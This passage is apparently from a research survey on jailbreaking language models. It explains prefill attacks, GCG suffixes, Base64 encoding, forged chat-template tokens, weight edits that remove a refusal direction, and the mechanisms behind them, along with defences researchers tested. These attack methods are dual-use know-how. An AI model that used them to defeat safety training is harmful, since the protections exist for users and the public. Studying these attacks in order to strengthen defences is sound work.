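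Prefilling still worked on newer open models in early 2026. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 of them, mostly with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found every model vulnerable. Trying all 115 prefills on each request succeeded on nearly 100% of requests for most of the large recent models, and on 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Although 115 attempts is a lot, sending the plain request that many times was much less effective against most of these models. Larger models in the same family were generally no harder to attack.

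Opening with generic agreement such as "Sure" is usually no longer enough, though. It worked on an average of 19.6% of requests across six models, compared with 47.1% when the opening also named the topic. Zou and colleagues had included the request in GCG's target opening for much the same reason.

### Why training leaves this gap

Standard training doesn't show a model how to recover after it starts a harmful reply. When people write example refusals, they refuse from the first word rather than beginning with bomb-making instructions and then switching to a refusal. Training on feedback leaves the same gap because it scores replies that the model writes itself. A model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely corrects what it would write next.

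Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that even when the training data contains full refusals, the model learns mostly from their first words. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score (the number from which the model computes its probability) is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 after a harmful request, the push is 0.98. Once the text reads "I apologize, but I", the base model may already give "cannot" a probability of 0.99, and the push is only 0.01. Training therefore mostly changes the opening, and the rest of the refusal relies on what the model learned in pretraining.

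The paper's proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. In its measurements on two Llama models, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to about 0.5. At that level the model can still learn a fair amount from the later tokens, so this effect can explain only part of the gap.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A year before Qi and colleagues' paper, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two other weaknesses of safety training. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict.

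In one test, researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a cheerful, compliant phrase. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions like this one, and a refusal would rarely follow such a phrase in the text the model learned from. The attack worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests, but on only 6% when the phrase was "Hello!". In another test, a list of rules forbidding the usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of requests, while the same list with the rules reversed worked on none. The samples are small (22% is seven requests), but the comparisons suggest that the particular instructions matter.

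The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, which GPT-4 had learned in pretraining. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests. The older GPT-3.5 answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the input, so GPT-4's greater capability made it easier to attack in this way.

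On GPT-4, encoding only the request worked 9% of the time, and encoding only the reply worked 6%. Encoding both worked much more often, which fits the shallow account rather well, since a reply in Base64 doesn't begin with "I cannot" or anything that looks like it.

Both accounts are needed. Wei and colleagues can explain why a disguised request gets a compliant first word, whereas the shallow account covers only what happens after that word. A prefilled request, however, can be in plain English, with no disguise or competing instructions. The shallow account predicts that prefilling will work and roughly how many tokens it will take. Prefilling could fairly be called another case of mismatched generalisation, with harmful openings as the kind of text that safety training left out, but that description does not single out the first five tokens.

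The two accounts also suggest different fixes. If the problem is depth, developers can train models on replies that start badly, but if it is coverage, they have to extend safety training to everything the model can understand, which keeps growing. Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would fix neither weakness, and training against known attacks didn't fix them either. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack they tried, but at least one of their other attacks worked for each of the 32 requests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to the coverage problem by combining attacks that a model resists individually, on the theory that its safety training didn't cover the combination.

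### Training models to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried to train a model to refuse even after the first few words of a harmful reply. They made 256 training examples in which a reply starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. Normal training data doesn't include such examples because they read oddly. They used the harmful start half the time and an ordinary refusal the other half, and mixed in harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

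| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| GCG suffix, the 330 requests used above | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varying the sampling settings, the same 330 requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model lost little of its usefulness. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Prefilling almost stopped working, but GCG suffixes still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests. A suffix stays in the input while the model writes its reply, so it may affect later words as well as the first few.

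The repair also weakens as the prefill gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, prefilled replies with harmful text up to thousands of tokens long. At 500 tokens, models with this kind of training refused only about 40% of the time. For ordinary chat models, including gpt-oss, a prefill of 25 tokens cut the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens. The test counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so it may have missed some refusals worded differently.

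Lyu and colleagues showed that a model can also be attacked after it starts to refuse. They let a reply begin as a normal refusal, then inserted a short harmful passage at a random point. Two chat models went on to give harmful content more than 75% of the time. Training on replies with harmful beginnings helped less against this attack than against prefilling. With 50 harmful tokens, the success rate on Llama-2 was 9.0% when the tokens came first and 22.3% when they came in the middle.

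The researchers therefore trained the model on interruptions throughout the reply. For each example, a program tried 32 positions and chose the one where the model most favoured continuing the harmful text. Training then taught the model to refuse from that position. The success rate of attacks using inserted passages fell to 3.4%, while the rate for prefilling stayed about the same, at 11.0%. In a separate test, GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests to the retrained model, compared with 34.5% for the original. So making a refusal last longer isn't enough by itself, because the model also has to be able to go back to refusing.

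Better use of ordinary safety data can help too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains on examples in a planned order and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop in log probability was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the baseline. In natural logarithms, that makes each token about 8,000 times less likely, instead of 27 times. The baseline's drop means that standard training can also have some effect well past the opening.

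### Using the start of the turn as a check

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to restore refusals without retraining. Since a model has learned to refuse at the start of its turn, their software recreates the start of a turn partway through a reply. Every so often, it copies the conversation, adds the chat-template tokens that open the model's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the real reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the reply continue.

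After 500 tokens of harmful text, this restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%. On Gemma 2, the rate was between 79% and 94%, depending on the set of requests. A second version reads the model's internal activations at the inserted tokens instead of waiting for it to write, and it detected nearly all the harmful text up to 2,500 tokens into a reply. The models evidently had the information to recognise the harmful text but didn't act on it while writing.

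The model can still output some harmful text before a check. The method also works only if the provider controls the software, since anyone running an open model on their own machine can leave out the checks.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, if a reply's opening decides the rest, developers can make a model safer by training it to begin every reply with a short assessment of what the user wants and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. The training targets attacks spread over several messages that each look harmless. On five sets of such conversations, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for a Llama model and from 46.1% to 93.4% for a Qwen model.

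The training also raised the Llama model's refusal rate from 10.0% to 20.4% on a test of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Attacks written by people still often worked, and only 58.5% of the model's replies to them were judged safe. When the researchers forced the decision to be "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even before training. Presumably an attacker who can prefill the reply could write the opposite decision.

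### Models that reason before they answer

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether the shallow account also holds for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and so often have hundreds of words in which to notice that a request is harmful. In the four open models they tested, much of the decision whether to refuse came before the reasoning.

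Researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, using only its internal activations at the first token of its reasoning. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The token itself was almost useless for predicting refusal. So in these models, the processing of the request has largely settled the outcome by the first token, and the choice of that token doesn't decide it.

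The reasoning that followed seldom had much effect on whether the model refused. Ri and colleagues cut it off after 20% of its length and had the model write eight answers from that point. These answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning passages alternated between supporting and opposing refusal, but most of these shifts had no measurable effect on the answer. This lack of effect is sometimes harmless, since a plainly dangerous request needs little thought. However, turning reasoning off left the usual outcome the same for 70% to 97% of requests, and turning it on made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

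*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reaches a similar view by switching off the parts of a model that its reasoning depends on. The model became much worse at reasoning, but its refusals barely changed. This fits the idea that refusal is a habit, though such a habit isn't necessarily easy to break.

Reasoning gives some protection against prefilling. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found a consistent benefit across 32 models, but it was only 5.8% against one of the more misleading prefills, and attacks at the start of the reply still worked well on Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Struppek and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b mostly resisted harmful text placed in its reasoning, which succeeded for 25% of requests, but other prefills succeeded for at least 99%.

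Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on whether one judges the reasoning or the final answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that prefilling usually harms the reasoning more than the final answer. Struppek and colleagues saw models write detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refuse in the answer. They counted these as successful attacks. This makes sense for open models, because whoever runs the model can read everything it writes. On a service that shows only the final answer, the same output would count as a refusal.

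Developers can train reasoning models to recover from a bad start, as Qi and colleagues did with ordinary chat models. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginning of another model's unsafe reasoning and rewarded them only if the final answer was safe. For harmless requests, they started the models with overcautious reasoning and rewarded helpful answers. This fills the gap in feedback training by scoring what the model does after a bad start. They used such starts for about half of the prompts. When every harmful prompt had one, the model didn't learn to begin safe reasoning by itself.

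With unsafe reasoning planted at the start, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave safe answers 98.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. It also answered more harmless requests. Against attacks not used in training, the gains over ordinary reinforcement learning were about as large, but the model gave safe answers less often. It still gave unsafe answers to about 12% of requests with a GCG suffix and to 15% to 21% of requests disguised as programming tasks. The model may fail to identify some of these requests as harmful, which would be the coverage problem that Wei and colleagues described.

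## What does a suffix change inside a model, and why does it work on others?

GCG scores a suffix only by how likely it makes an affirmative opening, so a successful search doesn't explain how the suffix works. In the open models whose internal activity researchers have measured, a suffix mostly works by drawing attention away from the harmful request just before the reply begins, which weakens an internal signal that normally leads to a refusal. These measurements also help explain why one suffix can work on many requests, but they are less useful for explaining why it sometimes works on a model that wasn't used in the search.

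### Activations and attention

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activations, which is often several thousand numbers long. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write what one layer does to token $i$ as

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

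where $x_i$ is the token's activations before the layer and $x_i'$ its activations afterwards. The MLP step is a calculation on one token's numbers alone. Attention is the only step that brings in information from other tokens.

Each layer has several attention heads. A head gives a weight to every token it can draw on, then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The weights always total 100%, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to the bomb request and 20% to the template. If an attacker adds a suffix that attracts three times as much weight as all the other tokens together, the request's share falls to 20%, even though its wording hasn't changed.

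Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the activations of the request's tokens, only what information from them reaches later tokens. In a chat, the tokens after the suffix are the template markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activations of the last marker, so these markers are a natural place to look for the decision to refuse.

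### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues recorded the activations at the template markers for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They defined the refusal direction as the average for the harmful set $H$ minus the average for the harmless set $B$:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

Each combination of layer and marker gives its own version of $r$. The researchers tested every version on a second, smaller set of instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects.

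Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be (2, 0). Adding it to a typical harmless activation gives (3, 1), which looks like a harmful one. Removing the direction means setting the first number to 0 and leaving the second alone. In general, with $\hat{r}$ standing for the direction scaled to length 1, removal is

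$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

and the researchers applied it to every token in every layer.

They did this to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction made models answer harmful requests. Qwen 7B normally gave harmful answers to 7.0% of 159 requests, but with the direction removed it gave them to 79.2%. GCG reached 79.5%, but it needed a separate search for each request.

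Anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them, which produces a new model, as fine-tuning does. This cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. The edited models scored about the same as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but slightly worse on a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

Adding or removing the refusal direction changes a model's behaviour, so the direction helps cause refusal. It is less certain what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and say it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". Removing it also didn't always stop refusals. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one, so it must have had some other way of refusing.

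They then used the direction to study a suffix by comparing three versions of 128 harmful requests: alone, with a suffix that worked, and with random tokens of the same length. At the last template token, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with random tokens. With the working suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction usually attend to the request, but with the suffix added, they attended to the suffix instead.

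This experiment tested only one suffix on one model of 1.8 billion parameters, but it suggested an explanation that later researchers could test on a larger scale.

### One direction or several?

Averaging over harmful requests gives only one direction, so it can't show whether others exist. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used gradients to search for directions that switch refusal on when added and off when removed. In every model they tested, they found up to five such directions at right angles to each other. Mixtures of these directions also controlled refusal, although the weakest mixtures became less effective as the number of directions grew.

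These could all reflect one mechanism, because removing one direction in an early layer can weaken another in a later layer even when the two are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that didn't affect each other in any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack worked better with each additional direction removed, and removing four worked better than removing the averaged direction.

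They also ran GCG with an extra loss term that rewarded suffixes for suppressing one of these independent directions. The resulting suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A suffix can therefore act on parts of the refusal mechanism that the averaged direction misses. Ordinary suffixes may not do so, since the search selected these for that effect.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, from help with crimes to questions too incomplete to answer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet adding almost any of the 11 made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The wording of the refusals depended on which direction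 was added. For example, the direction computed from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it isn't human.

On Gemma 2 9B, removing a direction computed from a single kind of request turned at most 14.1% of refusals into answers, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core, with smaller parts that depend on the subject and style.

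Recognising harm and refusing may also be partly separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 experiments in which Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and another for refusal at the template tokens after it. A jailbroken model could still represent the request as harmful while complying. This is plausible for a suffix attack because a suffix can't alter the activations of the request before it.

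A drop along the averaged direction is therefore a useful sign that a model is less likely to refuse, at least for harmful requests like those used to compute the direction. But the direction doesn't capture everything that can make a model refuse.

### How a suffix takes over the last tokens

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the attention explanation on many more suffixes. They ran GCG 300 times on Gemma2-2B, each time for a single harmful request, and included suffixes from intermediate steps for a total of 1,200. Pairing each suffix with 741 harmful requests gave nearly 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%, even though each had been optimized for only one request. So a suffix can become fairly universal without the multi-request search that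 Zou and colleagues designed to produce one.

They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention along one route at a time. When the template tokens before the reply couldn't attend to the suffix, almost every attack failed. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the first words of the reply, only occasionally stopped an attack.

A suffix does more than get the model to begin its reply with a word like "Sure", although GCG optimises only for that affirmative opening. When researchers prefilled the opening and blocked the same route again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes, so the opening alone was usually not enough to keep the reply going. Prefilling also worked better with a GCG suffix than with a meaningless string.

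Blocking a route can show that an attack needs it, but not that the route is enough. To test whether it is enough, the researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from each successful attack into the failed one, without changing the failed prompt. The model then complied in most cases. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate slightly. Some attacks still failed, so the template tokens account for most of the effect but not all of it.

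To measure how strongly each part of the input affects the last template token, they split the attention output there into contributions. Let $Y$ be the total output in one layer and $Y_T$ the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix. The group's dominance is

$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T,\, Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If $Y$ is (2, 0), with (1.8, 0.5) coming from the suffix and (0.2, −0.5) from everything else, the suffix's dominance score is (1.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) / 4 = 0.9, and the rest has 0.1. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1.

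They compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text: random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, forceful instructions to begin with something harmless such as a greeting, and forceful handwritten instructions to comply. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any of these. In some layers they accounted for almost all of the attention output, and the request's contribution nearly disappeared. Handwritten instructions to comply are also jailbreaks, so this level of dominance seems particular to optimised suffixes rather than necessary for every jailbreak.

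Suffixes with higher dominance tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 across 350 suffixes, in the layer where it was strongest, and 0.62 in a smaller test on a Qwen model. The pattern remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only in attempts that the model had refused, so the correlation reflects something about the suffix and not just a difference inside the model between successful and failed attacks.

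Increasing a suffix's dominance increased its success too. When GCG's loss also rewarded attention to the suffix, the average share of requests a suffix worked on rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1 8B. The rise was small on the Qwen model, from 35.1% to 38.6%.

In the opposite test, the researchers damped the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, cutting each to a tenth of its size. They had chosen prompts for which the attack worked 60% of the time. Damping reduced the success rate to 9.3% on Gemma2, 16.3% on Qwen and 23.7% on Llama, and lowered scores on ordinary tasks by at most about two percentage points. All the suffixes came from searches on undamped models, so an attacker who searched on damped models might do better.

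This kind of attack has to redirect attention to the wrong place, because reducing it isn't enough. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) switched off up to 20 of the attention heads that attend most to the system prompt, which removed at most one refusal in a test with 50 requests. In a test with 200 requests, adding tokens that redirected attention turned a refusal into an answer for 36% of the requests on Mistral-7B, 30% on Llama-3-8B and only 1% on Gemma-2-9B.

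### What prefilling changes instead

Prefilling gets the same result as a suffix without adding anything to the user's message. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) studied what prefilling changes inside the model. The main tests used four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and some tests were repeated on models with 7 and 14 billion.

Kwon trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations at the last token before the reply. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling the reply with "Sure, here is" cut the refusal rate from 100% to 3%. The probe's harm score averaged 0.975 for requests that the model now answered, 0.966 for requests it refused in the ordinary way, and 0.055 for harmless ones.

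The prefilled words can't affect the harm score, because they come after the token that Kwon measured. But the probe found a strong signal of harm at that token, when it could have found only a faint one, and the model still complied.

With a weaker prefill, the signal still affected whether the model refused. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29, and it was more likely to refuse those with higher harm scores. The full-strength prefill seems to overpower the signal without erasing it.

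Kwon next computed a harm direction from harmful and harmless requests and added it back into the activations at different points in the reply. Adding it over the prefill and about the first seven generated tokens restored refusal for 42% of requests. Adding it over the whole stretch tested restored refusal for 41%, compared with 6% for the second half alone and 9% for the first token alone. Some of this effect is not specific to harm, since random directions of the same size restored refusal for 14% of requests in a similar test.

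Part of the effect again depended on attention to the prefilled words. When the early part of the reply couldn't attend to them, the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Removing the same amount of attention to other tokens had almost no effect.

Kwon then repeated the test on the base model, which had no safety training. Harmful content also fell, from 64% to 25%. A prefill therefore seems to work mainly because language models continue the text they are given, and it doesn't need a special mechanism for disabling safety training. Once the chat model loses the prefill, it tends to go back to refusing, which the base model was never trained to do.

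As in the suffix experiments, a few tokens around the start of the reply matter most to the outcome, and attention carries the attacker's influence to them. This also fits the shallow account of refusal training, though Kwon's results suggest that several words matter, not just the first.

A suffix comes before the last template tokens and changes their activations, which weakens the refusal signal there. A prefill comes after those tokens, so it does not change the signal. This could explain why suffixes made prefilling more effective in Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests, since the two attacks act at different points and their effects can add up. It also means that a prefill can't evade a monitor that reads the activations just before the reply, but a suffix could.

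Kwon also found no single direction in Qwen that predicted refusal as well as the full activations did. Given one request that Qwen refused and one that it answered under the weak prefill, the best single direction ranked them correctly 73% of the time, compared with about 85% for a probe that used all the activations. The sample was only 70 requests, and in SmolLM2, a model that refused less often to begin with, one direction did as well as the full probe.

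### Why one suffix works on many requests

Dominance explains part of what makes a suffix universal, but some requests are also easier to jailbreak than others. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of both the suffix and the request in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

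For each combination they took two measurements along the refusal direction $v$. The first is how strongly the plain request triggers refusal, $\langle a, v\rangle$, where $a$ is the activations at the end of the request. The second is the push, or how far the suffix $s$ lowers that value:

$$\text{push} = \langle a, v\rangle - \langle a_{s}, v\rangle$$

Suppose one request has a value of 9 and another 6, and a suffix lowers both by 4, to 5 and 2. If the model refused everything above 3, this suffix would work only on the second request, while a suffix that lowered the values by 7 would work on both. Real models don't have a sharp threshold, so Ball and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates the odds of success. They included a third measurement, how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

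The first three rows of the table show how the odds of success change when each measurement rises by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) and the others are average. Positive numbers mean success becomes more likely. The last two rows show how much of the variation in success different measurements explain.

| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
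| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Request's own refusal signal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Movement in other directions | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Explained by these three together | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |
| Explained by similarity of meaning | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The effects are in log odds, so a value of 1.06 multiplies the odds of success by about 3 and a value of 3.61 by about 37. The push affected success on all four models. The request's own signal affected it on three, and the small effect on Llama-3.2 could be due to chance. On Vicuna, the request's own signal was the most important of the three factors, which may be because Vicuna's requests varied most in how strongly they triggered refusal.

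Similarity of meaning between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in suffix transfer on every model. A suffix made for the bomb request therefore has little advantage on another request just because both are about weapons. Some suffixes even failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

These figures make the importance of the push look a little more surprising than it is. The refusal direction measures how inclined a model is to refuse, so a suffix that lowers this signal should reduce refusals. The result shows that transferring suffixes work through the signal, but not why one string of gibberish lowers it more than another. Dominance may be part of the reason, because a suffix that crowds out the request at the last template tokens lets through less of what normally produces the refusal signal. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of a suffix's contribution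 and left its link to particular directions for later work.

Ball and colleagues also tried changing the factors directly. Rewarding a larger push during the search for suffixes raised their average success rate on Llama-3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% in the best of six settings, but lowered it in two others. Requests reworded to trigger refusal less were easier to jailbreak, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama-3.2). These experiments support a causal role for both factors, though changing either one gives an attacker little control.

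### Why a suffix can work on another model

The suffixes that Zou and colleagues found using Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on several commercial chatbots that the search had not used. Ball and colleagues studied this kind of transfer by trying suffixes from Llama-3.2, which was hard to jailbreak, on Qwen, which was easier, and vice versa. Llama-3.2's suffixes worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama-3.2. When Llama-3.2's suffixes were used on Qwen, the suffix's push and the request's own refusal signal again helped predict success. Too few of Qwen's suffixes succeeded on Llama-3.2 to tell whether the same was true there.

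Searching on a harder model may produce stronger suffixes. But Qwen is also the easier target, so suffixes from any source would probably work on it more often. Testing suffixes from both models on a third model would separate these two explanations. Eddoubi and colleagues found that suffixes from four other models often worked on Vicuna but never on Llama-2, which shows how much the target can matter.

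Imitation could explain the transfer to GPT-3.5, since Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model (the student) on the other's (the target's) answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the student transferred better to the target, and so did new attacks optimised on the student.

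Training the student on harmless conversations made it a better stand-in for the target when developing attacks, even though the training data included none of the target's responses to harmful requests. This is good evidence that imitation can increase transfer, but it doesn't show that imitation explains most of the transfer seen in 2023. The suffix found on Vicuna alone worked almost as often on Google's PaLM-2 as on GPT-3.5, and there is no obvious reason why a model trained to imitate ChatGPT should share so many weaknesses with PaLM-2.

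A broader explanation for why a suffix works on several models is that the models learn the same features. Researchers studying image classifiers had found that separately trained models often rely on the same fragile patterns, so an image altered to fool one can fool another. Language models might likewise form similar internal representations, and a suffix that exploits a flaw in one would then work on others with the same flaw.

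Angell and colleagues measured how similarly 20 open models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, represent prompts. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest activations. Two models are more similar the more their lists overlap. For example, if one model's three nearest prompts are A, B and C and the other's are B, C and D, they share two of four distinct prompts, a similarity of 0.5.

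They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, ten times each, and checked how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The predictions were always good for very similar models but sometimes poor for less similar ones. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the predictions improved more steadily with similarity.

Imitation also made the student's representations more like the target's, so the two explanations are compatible. Imitation is one way models can come to share features. But both results cover 33 kinds of jailbreak, including role play and encoded text, so they are weaker evidence about suffixes in particular.

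An older hypothesis suggests that a shared feature could be the meaning a model gives to a trigger. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) examined nonsense triggers for GPT-2 and found that the model represented them close to the offensive text they were meant to produce, so the gibberish may have had a meaning to the model. If other models represent it similarly, it could affect them too, but the paper left transfer between models as an open problem.

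The similarity might also come from shared training data, since developers train their models on much of the same public text. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models refused some requests before any safety training, and in which refusal directions found in chat models also worked in the base models. If different companies' models learn to refuse partly from the same text, they may end up with similar mechanisms. This explanation is plausible, but it has much less direct support than imitation because none of these studies varied only the pretraining data.

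### How often transfer fails

Any explanation also has to account for how often suffixes fail to transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that optimised suffixes transferred inconsistently across 13 open models. The journal version (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) softened the claim in the title and described the suffixes as "not consistently transferable".

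The type of safety training made a large difference. Models trained only on example answers refused plain harmful requests but were highly vulnerable to suffixes, and most suffixes found on them also worked on new kinds of request. Models trained on preferences between replies were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the search ran directly on them. This doesn't hold for every such model, since Zou and colleagues had a high success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was also trained on preferences. Still, the difference suggests that studies disagree about transfer partly because they attack different models. Many of the impressive results come from Vicuna, which is particularly easy to jailbreak.

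Zou and colleagues' results also differ from Meade and colleagues' partly because of how successes are counted. Zou and colleagues' best-known figures combine several attempts at each request, while Meade and colleagues examined how reliably suffixes transfer from one model to another. A suffix that transfers unreliably can still be useful to someone who can keep trying.

Ball and colleagues' results fit this unevenness. To transfer, a suffix must push the second model away from refusing, and far enough to overcome that model's own refusal signal. Transfer is more likely when the two models have similar representations, because the suffix may then push the second model in the right direction, but the push can still be too weak if that model was strongly trained to refuse.

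The biggest limit on this evidence is that researchers need a model's weights to look inside it, so they have studied open models, and mostly small ones. Arditi and colleagues tested their direction on models with up to 72 billion parameters, but traced the effect of a suffix only in one with 1.8 billion. Ben-Tov and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion, and Ball and colleagues' had 13 billion. These are chat models from 2025 or earlier that don't write out their reasoning before they answer. Joad and colleagues point out that models above 70 billion parameters may have richer or more redundant mechanisms, so directions that act alike in a small model could act differently in a larger one.

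## Can a single token or a planted trigger switch refusal off?

A GCG suffix is usually about 20 tokens long and works on a model that nobody has tampered with. Much shorter strings can also affect refusal, but people use the term "trigger token" for three different things. Planted triggers are strings that someone has taught the model to respond to by tampering with its training data, and they can switch refusal off reliably. Control tokens are the chat template's markers, which a user may try to type into a message, and they can strengthen other attacks. Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that a model learned badly in training, and there is little evidence that they defeat refusal. The universal triggers of 2019 belong with suffixes despite their name, because Wallace and colleagues found them by searching untampered models.

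### Control tokens typed by a user

The tokenizer treats each chat template marker as an indivisible unit, which *MetaBreak* (2025) calls a special token. A user can type the same characters into a message, and the tokenizer determines which tokens the model receives. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a twelve-character marker in Qwen3 that can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, even though the text looks identical.

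During chat training, the reserved token appears wherever a turn really begins or ends, so the model learns to treat it as a turn boundary. The model has no separate way to detect who typed the token. If a forged marker makes part of the user's message look like the start of the model's own reply, the effect is much like prefilling.

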